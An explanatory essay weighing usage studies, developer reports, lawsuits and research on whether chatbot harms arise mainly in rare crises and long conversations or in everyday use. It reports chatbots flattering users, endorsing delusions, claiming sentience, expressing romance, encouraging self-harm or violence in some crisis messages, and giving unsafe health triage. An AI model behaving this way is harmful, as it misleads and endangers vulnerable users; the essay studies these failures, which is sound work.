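# Where chatbot harms arise: what usage studies, developer reports, lawsuits and incident databases show

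## What chatbot harm is and how ordinary use is distributed

A language-model chatbot is a program that answers a person's messages with text it generates from patterns learned in training. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. People use chatbots to edit emails, plan dinners and do homework, and some also turn to them during a breakdown. Those who study chatbot harms disagree about where most of them arise. Some point to rare situations, such as a suicidal crisis or a delusion that grows over months of conversation. Others point to ordinary daily use, because small harms add up across a billion people. Still others think the topic and the person matter most, with risk highest for personal subjects and vulnerable users.

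The evidence in this dispute comes from four kinds of record. Usage studies analyse large samples of real conversations, usually with automated classifiers so that no person has to read the text. Developers publish their own reports and rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), for example, announced a 65 to 80% cut in replies that fell short of the company's standard. Lawsuits put individual cases, and sometimes the conversations themselves, into court files. Incident databases collect publicly reported cases in lists that anyone can search.

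### The terms

*Harm* means damage to a person's health, safety, finances, beliefs, choices or skills in which a chatbot's output played a part. For example, if a man reads in a chatbot's answer that he no longer needs his blood-pressure tablets, stops taking them and has a stroke, the stroke is a harm. This definition is deliberately broad. The man might have stopped taking the tablets anyway, and it is harder to decide how much of the stroke to attribute to the chatbot than whether to count it.

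An *incident* is a distinct, datable event of harm or near harm that someone has reported. If the man's daughter tells a newspaper about the stroke and the conversation before it, that is an incident. If nobody ever connects the two, the man was still harmed, but there is no incident. If a pharmacist catches the mistake in time and reports it, that is also an incident, even though nobody was harmed.

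*Exposure* is the amount of use in which a given harm could occur, measured in users, conversations or messages. For the stroke, exposure might be the two million conversations in a month in which someone asks about stopping a prescribed drug. The *harm rate* is the number of harms divided by exposure, so twenty such strokes in those two million conversations would be a rate of one in 100,000.

A *tail event* is a harm that arises in a situation making up a very small share of all use, such as a suicide attempt after a conversation in which the chatbot's replies encouraged it. Although such situations are rare, harm may be quite common within them. A *diffuse harm* is small damage spread over many ordinary uses, with no single event to report. An example is a student who has a chatbot draft every essay and by the end of the year writes a little worse than before.

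### One question that is really three

"Do harms concentrate in rare situations or in common use?" sounds like one question. It could mean any of these:

- Where is the harm rate per conversation highest?
- Where do most cases arise?
- Where does most of the total damage arise?

The answers can all differ. The figures below are invented, for one month of use, with damage in arbitrary units.

| Situation | Conversations | Harm rate | Cases | Damage per case | Total damage |
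|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute crisis | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| Health question | 50 million | 1 in 2,000 | 25,000 | 10 | 250,000 |
| Routine editing | 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |

Acute crises have by far the highest rate of harm, routine editing produces the most cases, and health questions cause the most damage. Any of these three rows could be called the place where harm "mainly" arises, depending on which measure is used.

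The damage column is also the least certain, because someone has to choose the weights. If a case in an acute crisis counts as 500 units of damage instead of 50, crises rank first for total damage too, even though they still supply only one case for every hundred from routine editing. Counting more cases would not show which weight is right.

The most useful measure of harm depends on who needs it. A developer deciding how a chatbot should respond to a person in crisis needs the rate of harm in that kind of conversation, regardless of how many other people are using the chatbot to edit cover letters. A regulator with a fixed budget cares more about total harm and how much of it the money could prevent.

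### From harms to recorded cases

Nobody observes the harm rate directly. What researchers have are counts: so many lawsuits, so many database entries, so many flagged conversations. The link between a count and the world is an identity:

recorded cases = exposure × harm rate × inclusion probability

*Inclusion probability* is the chance that a harm of a given kind ends up in a given record. Exposure times harm rate gives the number of harms that occur, and inclusion probability gives the fraction of them that somebody writes down. The equation holds by definition, so long as every recorded case is real and appears only once. (False reports and duplicates break it, and real records contain both.)

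Inclusion probability varies greatly between harms. A death that leaves a saved transcript and a grieving family has a fair chance of reaching a court or a newspaper, but the student's weaker prose has almost none. These differences give a record *selection bias*, meaning that the harms in it don't represent the harms that occurred. The probability also depends on the record. A delusion that never leads to a lawsuit might still appear in a study of chat logs.

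Two situations can have equal case counts but very different rates of harm. Suppose a database contains 50 cases from conversations in acute crisis and 50 from everyday questions about money, and that over the same period there were one million crisis conversations and 500 million conversations about money. If both kinds of harm were equally likely to reach the database, the harm rate in crisis conversations would be 500 times as high.

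The result changes if reporting is unequal. Half of all crisis harms might get into the database, but only one in 10,000 money harms, because most people who lose a few hundred dollars on bad advice blame themselves or never notice. The 50 crisis cases would then stand for 100 real ones, a rate of one in 10,000 conversations, and the 50 money cases would stand for 500,000 real ones, a rate of one in 1,000. Money questions would become the more dangerous of the two, by a factor of ten, even though the database entries are the same.

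In this example, money conversations have the higher harm rate if crisis harms are more than 500 times as likely as money harms to get into the database, because 500 is the ratio between the two exposures. If the reporting gap is smaller, crisis conversations have the higher rate. Anyone who argues from case counts is therefore relying on an estimate of this gap, usually without stating it. Even when the count and the exposure are known, a high count relative to exposure could come from either a high harm rate or a high inclusion probability.

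That leaves exposure as the term with the best data behind it, at least for ChatGPT.

### What people do with ChatGPT

The main source is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by economists at OpenAI and several universities. It follows the consumer product from its launch to July 2025, by which time around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The sample held about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*, though OpenAI's announcement of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives 1.5 million. The study's pipeline removed identifying details from the messages, and language models then sorted them by topic, whether they related to work, and what the user wanted. The researchers saw only these labels, not the messages. An outside vendor held the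 data on users' jobs and demographics, ran only queries approved in advance, and returned aggregates.

Nearly 80% of conversations were about three everyday topics: practical guidance, seeking information and writing. Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages. Other chatbots have a different mix. Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* compares that 4.2% with 33% for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, though the Claude figure covers only work-related conversations. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to 73% of the total over the period. Writing was the most common use of ChatGPT for work, at 40% of work-related messages, and about two-thirds of that was changing text the user already had.

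Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by intent. About 49% were "asking", where the user wanted information or advice. Another 40% were "doing", where the user wanted a finished product such as an email or code. The remaining 11% were "expressing", which covers feelings, chat and play. The "asking" messages may matter most for the study of harm, because people act on advice.

The topics that dominate news coverage of chatbot harm make up a small share of messages. The United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages and games and role-play for 0.4%. It lists the idea of AI as therapist and companion as a myth. That conclusion is too quick, because 1.9% is still about 49 million messages a day, based on the study's total of over 2.6 billion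 a day in June 2025, as reported by the technology site TechSpot.

### The picture in autumn 2026

OpenAI now regularly publishes usage shares under the name Signals. Version 3.0, released on October 26, 2026, uses one million consumer messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026, sorted with the same written instructions as the 2025 study. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) examined all 24 files in the release and found large shifts.

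| Type of request | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |

Practical guidance has been the largest category in every month since March 2025. The 4.6% for technical help includes maths and data analysis, so the share for coding alone must be lower, although the figure is sometimes quoted as the coding share. Some of the fall may be due to people moving their programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which the sample leaves out. Work-related requests dropped from 51.6% to 32.2%. (The 2025 study had work at 47% near the start of its period, so the two series do not quite match.) The share of requests from people aged 65 and over tripled, though only to 2.7%.

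Total use has grown faster than any of these shares has changed. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time of the 2025 study. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported more than one billion, and six days later its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a "collective" figure of 1.2 billion. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task.

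TechSpot reports about 451 million daily messages in June 2024, so traffic rose nearly sixfold in the year to June 2025. If the harm rate per message and the chance of a harm being recorded had stayed the same, lawsuits and database entries would also have risen nearly sixfold. A steep rise in these counts is therefore not enough to show that chatbots have become more dangerous.

### How far topic shares measure exposure

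Topic shares are a rough guide to exposure, and a poor one for some harms. According to the instructions OpenAI printed in the notes to the first version of Signals, the classifier identifies which capability the user is interested in, not what situation the user is in. Someone who wants help wording a message to a violent partner would probably count under writing. Health questions share a label with fitness, beauty and self-care, and that label falls under practical guidance, along with tutoring and how-to advice. There is no label for money or law. The 28.1% for practical guidance therefore includes questions about both chest pain and push-ups, and readers can't separate them using the published shares.

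The sample also has gaps. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans but not business accounts, which the company says probably understates business and technical use. Rijo quotes further exclusions for accounts without a declared age of at least 18, people who deleted their accounts, and people who opted out of having their data used for training. Leaving out business accounts matters little for most of the harms discussed here. Leaving out teenagers matters more, and leaving out deleted accounts might too, if people who had bad experiences with ChatGPT are more likely to leave.

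The unit also matters, because Signals counts messages, and a person who talks to ChatGPT for six hours a day sends far more of them than a person who asks for one recipe a week. A topic with 1.9% of messages could involve a tenth of all users now and then, or a small group of very heavy users. The difference is important to anyone worried about long conversations, but it can't be determined from the share of messages alone.

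A very small share of messages can also be a large number of messages. In the first version of the data, OpenAI rounded shares to the nearest 0.1%, so any category below 0.05% of messages would appear as zero. At June 2025 traffic, 0.05% is 1.3 million messages a day. A situation that occurs in one message in a million would appear about once in a monthly sample of a million messages, but about 2,600 times a day in actual use.

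## The view that serious harm arises in rare crises and long conversations

The most serious known chatbot harms come from situations that are rare in usage data. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, cite a count of at least 14 deaths linked to "delusional spiraling", in which someone talks with a chatbot at length and becomes sure of something outlandish. Other people have lost jobs, marriages or custody of their children. On one view, these cases share three features that ordinary use lacks: a user in crisis, a very long exchange, and a loop in which user and chatbot each build on the other's false statements. If serious harm requires all three, it is confined to a tiny share of use, and most people face little risk however often they use chatbots for everyday tasks.

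Long conversations are plausibly riskier because a chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far. If the first hundred messages treat the user as the discoverer of a new physics, the next reply will probably do the same, and the user will have read the claim many times by then. Someone who talks to a chatbot for most of the night is also less likely to go back to friends and colleagues who can point out a mistake than someone who asks one question and leaves.

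OpenAI has come close to stating this view. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company wrote that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. Its later *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) contrasts hundreds of millions of safe interactions a day with "the much rarer cases where added caution is needed".

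The company has an interest in believing this, since it implies that the product is safe for nearly everyone. But some psychiatrists hold a similar view. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that delusions can develop when a user's vulnerabilities and habits of use combine with a chatbot's false statements and sycophancy (its tendency to flatter and agree). Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue that intensive use may destabilise vulnerable people and "in rare cases" contribute to psychotic symptoms.

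### Nineteen people's chat logs

The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026; an LLM is a large language model). The researchers collected whole chat histories from people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some volunteered through an online survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and was advertised on social media, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit support group for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories.

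The team excluded non-English logs, logs that were hard to parse, such as image files, and logs with no apparent evidence of delusions. Nineteen people remained. Because of the last exclusion, the presence of delusions in all 19 logs does not show how common delusions are among people whom chatbots harm.

The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One person's log accounts for 31% of the messages, and three people's logs account for more than half. Most conversations were short, with a median of 14 messages, but each of the 14 people who handed over more than one conversation had at least one with more than 550. The longest conversation had 5,067 messages.

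The researchers described the logs using 28 codes, each for one behaviour by the user or the chatbot. They started from themes they noticed while reading, drew on clinical questionnaires about psychosis, and narrowed down an initial list of 53 codes. They then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages as context. Most codes counted as present at a score of 7 or higher, but those about harm to oneself or others needed at least a 9.

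The team checked 560 of the model's judgments, 20 per code, with three researchers judging each. The model's judgments matched the human majority 78% of the time. Nearly all of its errors were false alarms, with the majority rejecting 116 of the 299 messages it had flagged. The model did much worse on some codes than others, as the right-hand column shows.

| Behaviour | Average share of messages | Flags that the human majority accepted |
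|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot brings in awakening, emergence or similar themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
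| User expresses friendship with the chatbot | 21.6% | 5 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The figure for grand significance is probably much too high, while the one for claims of sentience looks fairly solid.

Acute crises were rarer in these logs than the view might suggest. Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. Only three participants wrote five or more of the suicidal messages, and only two wrote that many violent ones. Chatbots responded inconsistently. They discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help after 56.4% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. The paper gives two figures for encouragement of violence, 17% and 33%. One participant died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

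Romance was far more common, with 15 of the 19 users expressing romantic interest in the chatbot in at least five messages. Within three messages of a user expressing such interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest itself and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

Moore and colleagues also tested how each behaviour related to the length of the conversation. For every message they counted how many more were still to come, then fitted a regression for each code:

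log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (position in the conversation) + error

The position term limits the comparison to messages at the same relative point in a conversation, such as halfway through. e^β₁ is the ratio of the remaining length with the behaviour to the remaining length without it. It was above 2 when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and above 1.5 when the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

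Flirtation may keep people talking, but people may also be more likely to start flirting when they are already deep in a long conversation. The regression also pools everyone's messages, so a few participants who often flirt and have very long conversations could produce much of the pattern. Because every participant reported harm, the result does not show whether long conversations do more damage than short ones.

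*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) separately examines mutual escalation in 19 users' logs from the same project. It uses a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades turn by turn. This model fitted much better than a version in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but half of that effect was gone in under half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted almost twice as long.

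The largest accumulated effect was the chatbot's influence on its own later messages, which had a half-life of two and a half turns. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, because people start a delusion and the chatbot sustains it. This fits the view well, but the evidence comes from the order of messages, not an experiment, so a manic episode that intensifies over several days could also push both sides of the conversation in the same direction.

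### 185 reports to a support group

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covered a larger group but had much less information about each person. It used reports that the Human Line Project had collected through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. The researchers removed duplicates, empty responses and reports with too little detail, which left 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from other people, mostly relatives and partners. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded what each account described.

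| Feature | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Social isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Job loss | 13.7% | 20.0% |
| Intensive use | 14.7% | 31.1% |

The two groups nearly agree on hospital admission, which is hard to overlook, but differ greatly on isolation. This may be because the form for relatives asked about isolation directly, and because someone absorbed in a chatbot may not feel isolated. Relatives also described four deaths by suicide. Across both groups, the raters found that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102 reports with clear delusions.

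The first-hand accounts are the best source on reasons for use, because the other form had no question about them. Creativity or leisure was a reason in 33.7% of those accounts, companionship in 31.6%, emotional support in 30.5%, work or education in 25.3%, and advice also in 25.3%. Many people had several reasons.

The researchers found intensive use in only 22.7% of all reports, which fits poorly with the view that long conversations are the key. They defined it as use during most waking hours, or repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or overnight. The figure is a minimum, because the form for relatives didn't ask about hours of use and many people may not have mentioned them. The definition is also demanding, since a person could have a 600-message conversation over two weeks of evenings without meeting it. Even so, these reports don't establish that extreme use is typical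 of the harm.

They also don't independently confirm the chat-log study, since both drew on the same support group and may include some of the same people. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as "preliminary signal detection" and warn against reading them as evidence of prevalence or causation.

### Newer models in the same conversations

Most of the logs come from GPT-4o, so the problem might have been specific to that model. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving newer models 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 of the users' real conversations. At each user turn, the model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. Its replies were left out of later prompts, so they never changed the course of the conversation. A separate model scored the replies for 16 behaviours.

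All the tested models produced less delusional content than the original chatbots. The fairest measure of progress compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 15.6% in this category, with GPT-4o, which scored 50.3% when the researchers reran it on the same material. That is a large improvement, though smaller than the drop from the 86.2% scored by the original transcripts, most of which GPT-4o had written. The researchers had deliberately picked stretches where the chatbot behaved badly, and a second attempt at the same reply will often be less bad. The original chats may also have involved memory and hidden instructions that the test lacked.

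Other models improved much less. One version of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored about 70% on delusional content, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, discouraged harm in only 5% of the replies the researchers checked for this. No model was free of the behaviours. Even GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so these figures describe the first half of 2026 better than the present.

DelusionEval also provides the best evidence that length matters, because the researchers controlled how much of the conversation each model saw. Adding 350 earlier messages from the same conversation raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. For GPT-5.4, each extra 100 messages raised delusional content by about four percentage points, after adjusting for how often the earlier replies had already shown such behaviour. These results support what OpenAI wrote about its safeguards in 2025.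 However, the test measured only replies, which no live user was reading, so it can't show how many more people would come to harm.

### The missing comparison group

Suppose that ten million people use a chatbot, that 100 of them come to serious harm, and that 90 of those 100 had at some point had a conversation of more than 500 messages. Whether this is strong evidence that long conversations are dangerous depends on how many of the other 9,999,900 people had one too. In this example, 100,000 users have had such a conversation.

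| | Seriously harmed | Not seriously harmed | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a conversation of over 500 messages | 90 | 99,910 | 900 in a million |
| Never had one | 10 | 9,899,990 | about 1 in a million |

Here the harm rate is about 900 times as high among people with very long conversations. If three million users had had one, the rates would be 30 in a million for them and 1.4 in a million for everyone else, and the ratio would drop to about 21. With nine million such users, both rates would be 10 in a million and length would make no difference. The "seriously harmed" column is the same in all three versions, and it is the only one that a study of harmed people can fill in. Such a study can show how common long conversations are among harmed people, but testing the view requires knowing how common harm is among people who have long conversations.

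The missing numbers would probably support the view that serious harm arises in long conversations. Even among the harmed users, the median conversation was 14 messages long, so it is unlikely that nine out of ten users in general have had one of over 500. But chatbots may praise people who are drafting cover letters about as often as they praised these 19 users, and if so, the 65% figure is not evidence of danger. Checking this would have required applying the same codes to the logs of heavy users who came to no harm. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that several of their codes also fit ordinary conversations, and they advise against using the codes to tell delusional logs from other logs.

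Even the first column of the table would be incomplete in practice, because both studies found people largely through a support group for emotional harm. The man who stopped his blood-pressure tablets would have little reason to look for such a group, and his log would not have met the test for delusions. The shared features therefore describe one kind of grave harm.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* puts the prevalence of documented cases in which a chatbot worsened psychosis at 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis. It also cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither figure separates long conversations from short ones, so they can't show whether harm is more common in long conversations. Developers could make that comparison because their logs include long conversations that led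 to no harm. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymised data on both confirmed harm and worrying patterns of use that led to no reported harm, which would begin to fill this gap.

### Ordinary beginnings

Several of the best-known delusional spirals began with everyday use. Eugene Torres, an accountant whose case Chandra and colleagues describe, first used the chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, had spent a couple of years asking ChatGPT everyday questions, such as whether his dog would die from eating shepherd's pie, as Michigan Public (2026) reports. Then a question about pi grew into a supposed new framework for understanding the world.

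Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describes a man in his twenties who started using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and then for deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania and became convinced that he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

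How often these cases begin with ordinary use depends on what counts as ordinary. Moore and colleagues summarise each of their 19 cases in a few sentences. One person began by asking for career advice, and five others seem to have started with fiction, physics or ideas for inventions, which makes six if all of those topics count. None of the summaries mentions schoolwork or office tasks, but they are too short to rule out such uses. In the 185-report study, 24 of the 95 first-hand accounts mention work or education and 12 mention administrative tasks. Some accounts may mention both, so the combined share is between 25% and 38%, although the coding doesn't show which use came first. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people and found that they "often" began with practical tasks before moving into emotional support, role-play or intensive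 collaboration.

These beginnings make it harder to separate harms that arise in rare uses from those that arise in common ones. The question about the dog and the later theory of everything came from one person using one product, and a usage study would have classified the question as everyday guidance. But these beginnings don't show that everyday use is dangerous. Most ChatGPT conversations concern everyday matters, so most people who later come to harm would have started with such conversations even if those contributed nothing to the harm. Here too, there is no comparison with the millions of other students who used ChatGPT for a thesis.

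The beginnings of these cases suggest that developers can't identify the people at risk when they first open the program. A safeguard would have to detect the drift as it happens.

### Severity as a reason to act

Defenders of the view can accept these gaps in the evidence and still argue that crises should come first, because death is irreversible and a chatbot that handles a suicidal user correctly 99 times can do terrible damage on the hundredth. OpenAI takes this position when it calls such cases "uncommon, but critically important to get right", and even uncommon cases are numerous at ChatGPT's scale.

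The argument is stronger if protection barely worsens the service for ordinary users. OpenAI now has a model write short notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In the company's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes. If the same is true in real use, a developer doesn't need to know the exact harm rate before adding the protection.

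But severity alone doesn't show where most of the harm arises or which remedy would work. For example, ending every conversation at 500 messages should prevent some harm if length weakens the safeguards, as DelusionEval suggests. The limit may help little if very long conversations are mainly a sign that someone is already desperate or manic, because that person can start a new conversation and carry on.

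## The view that most damage comes from everyday use

According to a rival view, ordinary use causes most of the damage, even though crises get the attention. Chatbots flatter people, make confident mistakes, give poor advice about health and relationships, and do work that people would otherwise learn from. Each of these usually does a person very little harm. But at 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day, one small harm in every 100,000 messages would add up to 26,000 harms a day and more than nine million a year, almost all of them unreported.

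Defenders of this view don't have to show that everyday use is dangerous for any particular person. They do have to show that flawed answers lead to damage, which takes several steps:

harms = answers × share with a serious flaw × share of those that users act on × share of those actions that do damage

Suppose people ask 100 million health questions in a month and a tenth of the answers have a serious flaw. If users act on 5% of the flawed answers and 1% of those actions cause harm, there are 5,000 harms. If users act on half of the flawed answers instead, there are 50,000. An audit that measures only how often answers are flawed would give the same result in both cases.

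### Flattery in personal advice

Some of the best experimental evidence is about flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common it is. They asked 11 models personal questions and compared the replies with advice from top-voted Reddit answers and professional columnists. The models explicitly approved of the user's actions about 50% more often than the people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts where the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

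Another of their figures sounds worse than it is. For 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, the models' approval rate was 47%. That rate counts only replies that explicitly took a side, and the median model did so about 1,432 times, so a typical model approved outright in roughly one reply in ten. (A reply that takes no side can still come across as approval, as the researchers point out.)

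The team ran two randomised experiments on how flattery affects people. In one, 804 people read about a person in a made-up conflict, then read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the human consensus that the person was in the wrong. They then answered as if they were that person. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to flatter or not to. Both experiments used seven-point scales.

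| Effect of flattery on | Made-up conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points (28% lower) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |
| Belief in being right | +2.04 points (62% higher) | +1.04 points (25% higher) |

The smaller effects are the better guide, because those participants were talking about their own lives. Even so, the researchers measured intentions right after the chat and didn't check whether anyone later apologised. The first experiment may also overstate the effect of flattery, because the other group read a reply that went against the person, and that criticism could account for part of the gap.

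In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The flattered group rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

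The difference is 0.20 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) In a random pair with one person from each group, the flattered person would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so flattery seems to have changed how people felt about their social lives more than it changed what they did.

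These effects showed no sign of fading while use continued, which addresses a common objection to laboratory findings. The flattered group was more inclined than the neutral group to ask the chatbot for advice instead of friends and family. This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, and people felt more understood by the chatbot over time. The study can't show how long the effects would last after someone stopped, but that matters less for a person who uses a chatbot every day.

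Another of the team's results counts against the view. In a separate experiment, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict, with either a flattering chatbot or a neutral one. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot didn't blame the other person more, and they were no worse at seeing that person's side. This makes it more likely that criticism accounts for part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams measured different things.

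People also like being flattered. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. In both experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the quality of flattering replies about 9% higher. Users in real chat logs also often approve of replies that could mislead them. If flattery does harm people, they are likely to be satisfied with the replies that harm them.

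### Wrong answers about news and health

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest tests of factual errors in chatbot answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers.

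Many of these problems would do a reader little damage. The most common kind, in 31% of answers, concerned sources, and some of those errors mainly hurt the broadcaster that the assistant misquoted. Major errors of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information, are more relevant here. Journalism.co.uk's *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error* reports them in 20% of answers. Gemini also pushed up the overall figure, with serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants.

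The audit is more than a year old, and both ChatGPT and Gemini have moved to newer models since. Error rates were already falling. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a BBC study in February 2025 found significant problems in 51% of answers, compared with 37% in the later audit. (The 37% presumably covers only comparable questions, since the overall figure was 45%.)

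Defenders of the view can reply that a lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. A fall from 51% to 37% cuts the share of flawed answers by just over a quarter, but ChatGPT's traffic grew nearly sixfold in the year to June 2025. If news questions grew as fast, people would have received more than four times as many flawed answers. But news is a small part of chatbot use, and at the time of the audit only 7% of people who followed news online got it from AI assistants.

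Health questions are more common, and a wrong answer can matter more. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper about how chatbots advise patients, cites a test of the consumer tool ChatGPT Health. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, a mistake that could be fatal. It recommended care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home, which mostly wastes time and money and causes worry.

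The test used written case descriptions, so it shows what the tool recommends but not what a frightened person with chest pain would do next. But *CARE-Bench* also cites a survey in which 41% of people who got health information from AI said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. Clear emergencies are probably a small share of health questions, so a chatbot could give bad advice in half of them and still help most users. Users also can't easily tell when advice was bad. A man who is told his chest pain can wait, and whose pain then passes, will remember the advice as good even if he should have gone to hospital.

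### What users do with a wrong answer

An error does no damage if the user notices it or ignores it. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a national survey of 1,505 American adults from May 2026, in which 66% of users said they cross-check answers against other sources. About half had given up on a particular chatbot because it was inaccurate or performed poorly. Experimental evidence also suggests that people don't follow AI advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (Ungless et al., 2026) cites a study in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified.

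This weakens the argument from error rates, though less than you might expect from the 66% figure. People who say they check answers probably don't check every one, and 73% of users in the same survey follow a chatbot's recommendations at least sometimes. Ungless and colleagues cite another study in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

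Users are also more likely to catch some errors than others. If people reject badly justified advice, the errors they accept will be the ones with a convincing explanation. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, and people may check less as they come to trust the answers. So users could act on a larger share of errors even as errors become less common.

### Asking people whether a chatbot harmed them

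Researchers can skip these steps by surveying people directly about harm. Advanced Television's *Research: 5m+ Brits harmed by AI chatbot advice* (2026) reports that 23% of AI users in a survey from Uswitch, a British price-comparison service, said incorrect chatbot advice had caused them a real problem. The problems included embarrassment (30%), financial losses (25%), health scares (24%) and damaged relationships (21%).

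The 23% is probably a share of the people who had asked a chatbot for personal advice. They made up 43% of UK adults, or about 23 million people, and 23% of 23 million is 5.3 million, which matches the headline figure. If so, about one UK adult in ten reports a harm. None of the lawsuits or databases could contain close to 5.3 million cases.

But the survey is weak evidence. Uswitch is a company looking for publicity, and the article gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions. The most common problem was embarrassment, and there is no sign that the survey separated brief awkwardness from the loss of someone's savings. People might also blame a chatbot for a decision they would have made anyway.

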